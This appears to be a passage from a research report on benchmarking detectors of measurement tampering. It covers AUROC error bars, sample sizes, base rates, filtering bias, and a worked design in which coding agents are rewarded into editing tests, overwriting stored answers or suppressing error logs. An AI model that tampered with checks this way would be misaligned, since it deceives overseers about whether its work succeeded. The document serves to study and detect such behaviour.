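A benchmark's difficulty depends on the model as well as the data. On the population task, detection fell from perfect on Mistral to almost chance on Llama. Giving every model the same training doesn't remove this dependence. EleutherAI trained its quirky models until the loss on held-out data began to rise and kept the best version, so further training would probably not have made Llama quirkier. Yet Llama was less confident in its answers than Mistral and, on prompts that named Bob, leaned further towards the correct answers that only Alice was supposed to give.

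A designer should therefore measure the ceilings and check for the intended behaviour separately in each model. The designer should exclude any model that never learned the behaviour before anyone sees the detectors' scores, and should report results for each model, since an average of a perfect score and a chance-level score describes neither model.

Equal tuning means giving every method the same starting model, the same number of attempts and the same freedom in choosing settings. None of those choices may use labels from the test set. If a method learns from a measurement predictor, the baselines that can use one should get the same predictor.

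The rule for choosing settings is harder to equalise. Daniels and colleagues chose settings by the loss on held-out data, which needs no labels from the untrusted set. In an experiment on bird photographs, this rule gave extremely poor results for D-BAT, probably because D-BAT can overfit its own disagreement loss. They therefore chose D-BAT's settings by accuracy on the same kind of data as the labelled set. That was sensible, but someone has to see the poor results before making such an exception. It would be safer for each method's designers to specify a selection rule in advance and test it on a different dataset.

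### How many examples a comparison needs

The validation set for the generated stories contains 675 examples, of which about 88 (13%) are fake positives and 108 (16%) are real positives. This gives 9,504 real-fake pairs. The pairs are far from independent, because each real positive appears in 88 of them and each fake in 108, so one unusually convincing fake can make a detector misrank dozens of pairs. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.86 is therefore larger than the 0.004 that independent pairs would give.

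Hanley and McNeil (1982) derived a formula that takes this into account. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ real positives and n₀ fakes,

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the probability that two randomly chosen real positives both outrank the same fake, and Q₂ the probability that one real positive outranks two fakes.

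With A = 0.86, Q₁ is 0.7544, Q₂ is 0.7953 and A² is 0.7396. The three terms in the numerator are then

- A(1 − A) = 0.12
- 107 × 0.0148 = 1.58
- 87 × 0.0557 = 4.84

They add up to 6.55, and dividing by 9,504 gives a variance of 0.00069. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.026, which is about seven times the standard error for independent pairs. The 95% interval is about 0.81 to 0.91.

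The formula is an approximation because it uses only the AUROC and the two group sizes. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses all the individual scores. The two methods agreed closely on 40 sets of results, and the largest disagreements were on sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. The formula is therefore good enough for planning a benchmark with a few hundred examples.

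An interval of 0.81 to 0.91 doesn't mean that two detectors must differ by 0.10 before we can separate them. When both detectors score the same stories, an unlucky selection of stories tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them is more stable than either score. As *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* sets out, the variance of the difference is

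V(A₁ − A₂) = V(A₁) + V(A₂) − 2 × covariance(A₁, A₂)

If two AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.026 and are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard error of 0.037. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 0.017. Researchers can estimate this standard error without a formula by resampling. The software package *pROC*, for instance, draws 2,000 new samples from the original examples by default, recalculates both AUROCs for each, and measures how much their difference varies.

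The same formulas give the required size of a test set. For AUROCs near 0.86, the table lists the number of real positives and the number of fakes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, assuming equal numbers of each.

| True difference | Different examples for each detector | Same examples, correlation 0.5 | Same examples, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
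| 0.10 | 110 | 55 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 440 | 220 | 90 |
| 0.02 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 550 |

The stories dataset is large enough to detect a difference of 0.10, and perhaps one of 0.05 between two similar detectors, but much too small to detect a difference of 0.02.

These calculations treat each detector as fixed, but retraining it with a new random seed would change its score even on the same examples. This effect could be large. The two published scores for probing for evidence of tampering on the stories are 0.86 and 0.961. Even if the studies had used entirely different stories, the standard error of the difference due to sampling would be only 0.030. The actual difference is more than three times that, so the choice of examples can't plausibly explain it.

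The two sources of error add up as variances:

SE² = SE²(examples) + s²/R

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between two detectors from one seed to another, and R is the number of seeds. Suppose the examples contribute 0.017 and s is 0.04. With one seed, the total standard error is 0.043, and with eight seeds it is 0.022. More seeds can never bring it below 0.017, and more examples can't reduce the part that comes from training.

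Pairing also helps here. Roger and colleagues found that their techniques' scores were somewhat correlated across the eight variants of the diamond data, which leave out different templates. Subtracting the baseline's score from the technique's within each variant and averaging the differences removes some of the shared variation. Pairing by seed does the same, provided both detectors start from the same measurement predictor for each seed.

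### When tampering is rare

A precise AUROC can still give a false impression of how useful a detector would be. For example, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real successes has an AUROC of 0.98 if the scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width. That would be near the top of most of the tables above.

Now suppose that 1% of 10,000 apparent successes are fake, so there are 100 fakes and 9,900 real successes. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 495 of the real successes, so only 15% of its alarms are correct. Catching all 100 fakes would raise this to only 17%, because most of the alarms come from the 5% of real successes that the detector wrongly flags. The next table shows the same detector at other rates of tampering.

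| Share of apparent successes that are fake | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Many benchmarks resemble the first row because their designers sensibly include plenty of fakes to measure the AUROC precisely. But a designer who reports the proportion of alarms that are correct has to recalculate it for a realistic share of fakes.

At a tampering rate of 1%, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. The stories include only 108 real positives, which is too few to establish such a low rate, because 1% of 108 is about one story. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 2.7%. Measuring a rate of 0.9% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 9,000 real positives.

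Whether 15% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer has to investigate each one, most of the work is wasted. If the developer just drops the flagged examples from the training data, the detector is quite useful, because this would lose only 5% of the real successes and cut the share of fakes from 1% to about 0.1%. Roger and colleagues think it plausible that dropping a fixed percentage of the most suspicious examples would be enough to avoid tampering in practice. They also think developers can tolerate some tampering, provided that the detectors learn from it and eventually drive the rate to zero. Benchmark designers should therefore state the intended use and report the share of fakes caught at a false-alarm rate that suits it.

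### Examples chosen because a baseline fails

Keeping only the examples that the baseline gets wrong makes an easy benchmark harder, but it also exaggerates other methods' advantage over the baseline. Suppose a baseline detector and a second detector each classify 80 of 100 examples correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the 20 examples that the baseline gets wrong, the baseline scores 0% and the second detector scores about 80%, although the two are equally accurate on the full set.

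Filtering with a panel of models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Li (2026) proved in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a panel member's own vote can't raise its score on the examples that the filter keeps. For example, if a filter keeps only the examples that fewer than two of four models solve, model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the example. The filter then removes the example if A solves it, and keeps it as a failure for A if A doesn't.

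Filtering can also disadvantage models that took no part in it. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that when half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line were at a modest disadvantage. The models that voted were still penalised when they answered in a different prompt format.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with 18 different models. Although they trained the filtering models separately from the models they evaluated, a model did much worse when the filter used the same pretrained model. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter.

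Some of that reordering was probably noise. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI dataset, but none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing would give about 33%. When all the scores fall within about 10 percentage points, a few answers can change the order. Phang and colleagues also found that the filter kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed about the label. The filtered benchmark was harder partly because its labels were less certain, and a higher score on such examples doesn't necessarily mean a model is better at the task.

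For tampering, it is safest to select hard examples with a filter unrelated to any detector being compared, or by a rule that involves no model, such as the number of rigged sensors. The designer should also report results on both the full and filtered sets, because if a technique wins only on the filtered set, the filter may have produced the win.

A rule that involves no model avoids this bias, but it still changes what a result describes. If W is the share of real positives that the rule excludes, a technique's lead over another on all of them is

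lead on all = (1 − W) × lead on the scored examples + W × lead on the excluded examples

Li uses this form for excluded test items, and it works for the Real vs Fake AUROC because that score is an average over real positives. On the diamond data, probing for evidence of tampering beat ACE by less than 0.01. If the excluded programs make up half of all real positives, a 0.01 lead on them would put ACE ahead overall, and ACE could well have such a lead.

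A benchmark can also be unrealistically difficult for reasons other than filtering. Roger and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to solve the version of the stories that includes whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering, even if robust detection is possible in practice. Such data can show how a technique fails, but not how often it would fail on real tampering.

One can at least measure how artificial the examples look. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied audits in which one AI system, Petri, stages situations to test another. Their "realism win rate" measures how hard it is to distinguish the staged transcripts from real use. In audits for reward hacking, this rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when they gave Petri system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

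### A worked design

Suppose researchers want to know whether probing for evidence of tampering beats simple baselines at detecting tampering by coding agents. Each task is to repair a fault in a web service. After each repair, the researchers take three measurements: the test suite results, a replay of recorded requests compared with stored answers, and the error log. They determine whether the service actually works by running sealed tests on a clean copy and having two people review the repair.

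An agent could edit the tests, overwrite the stored answers or suppress the log. To elicit tampering without asking for it, the researchers train agents in an isolated environment and reward them separately for each measurement that reports success. An agent that fools only one or two measurements still gets some reward, so failed attempts should be common. Roger and colleagues suggest a similar change to the reward to collect enough tampering to study. The services and tools come from real projects, and the data include honest repairs where there was good reason to change a test or a log setting.

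The trusted set consists of easy repairs on which the sealed tests and the reviewers confirm all three measurements. These repairs vary in length as much as the untrusted ones and have the same format. The test set has 4,000 real positives and 500 fakes. It needs that many real positives to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. At a rate of 1%, the standard error would be 0.16 percentage points.

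The researchers use two versions of the training data, one with the failed attempts and one without. They use four base models with eight seeds each, and try 20 combinations of settings for every detector. Before training any specialised technique, they record what they would conclude from each possible result.

| Result | Conclusion agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| Keywords, length or half the input predict the label through a clue that real use would not contain | Repair the data and start again |
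| A probe trained on true labels scores below 0.85 | No verdict on probes for that model |
| The best baseline is within 0.10 of that probe | Too easy for that model |
| The technique fails on the positive control | Fix the code, or reject the technique if the code is correct |
| All checks pass, and the 95% interval for the technique's gain lies entirely below 0.05 on most of the remaining models | The result counts against the technique |
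| The technique gains at least 0.05, but gains just as much without the failed attempts | It works, but not for the reason its designers gave |

If at least two models don't pass the checks, the experiment is inconclusive. It is also inconclusive if the interval includes 0.05, in which case the researchers need more seeds or examples.

The threshold of 0.05 is a judgement about how large a gain would justify reading activations, but the sample is large enough to support it. At an AUROC of 0.86 and a correlation of 0.5 between detectors, the examples contribute a standard error of 0.007 to the difference. If the difference varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, eight seeds contribute 0.011, for a combined standard error of about 0.0125. On a single model, the interval for a technique with no real gain would then fall entirely below 0.05 well over 90% of the time.

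Before the main comparison, the technique's designers look at the positive control and read a sample of the failed attempts, then state whether the attempts involve the same kinds of interference as the fakes. If they say no, the researchers change the data or withdraw the test. If they say yes and the technique still gains less than 0.05, the designers can't later blame the failure on data that lacked the right structure.
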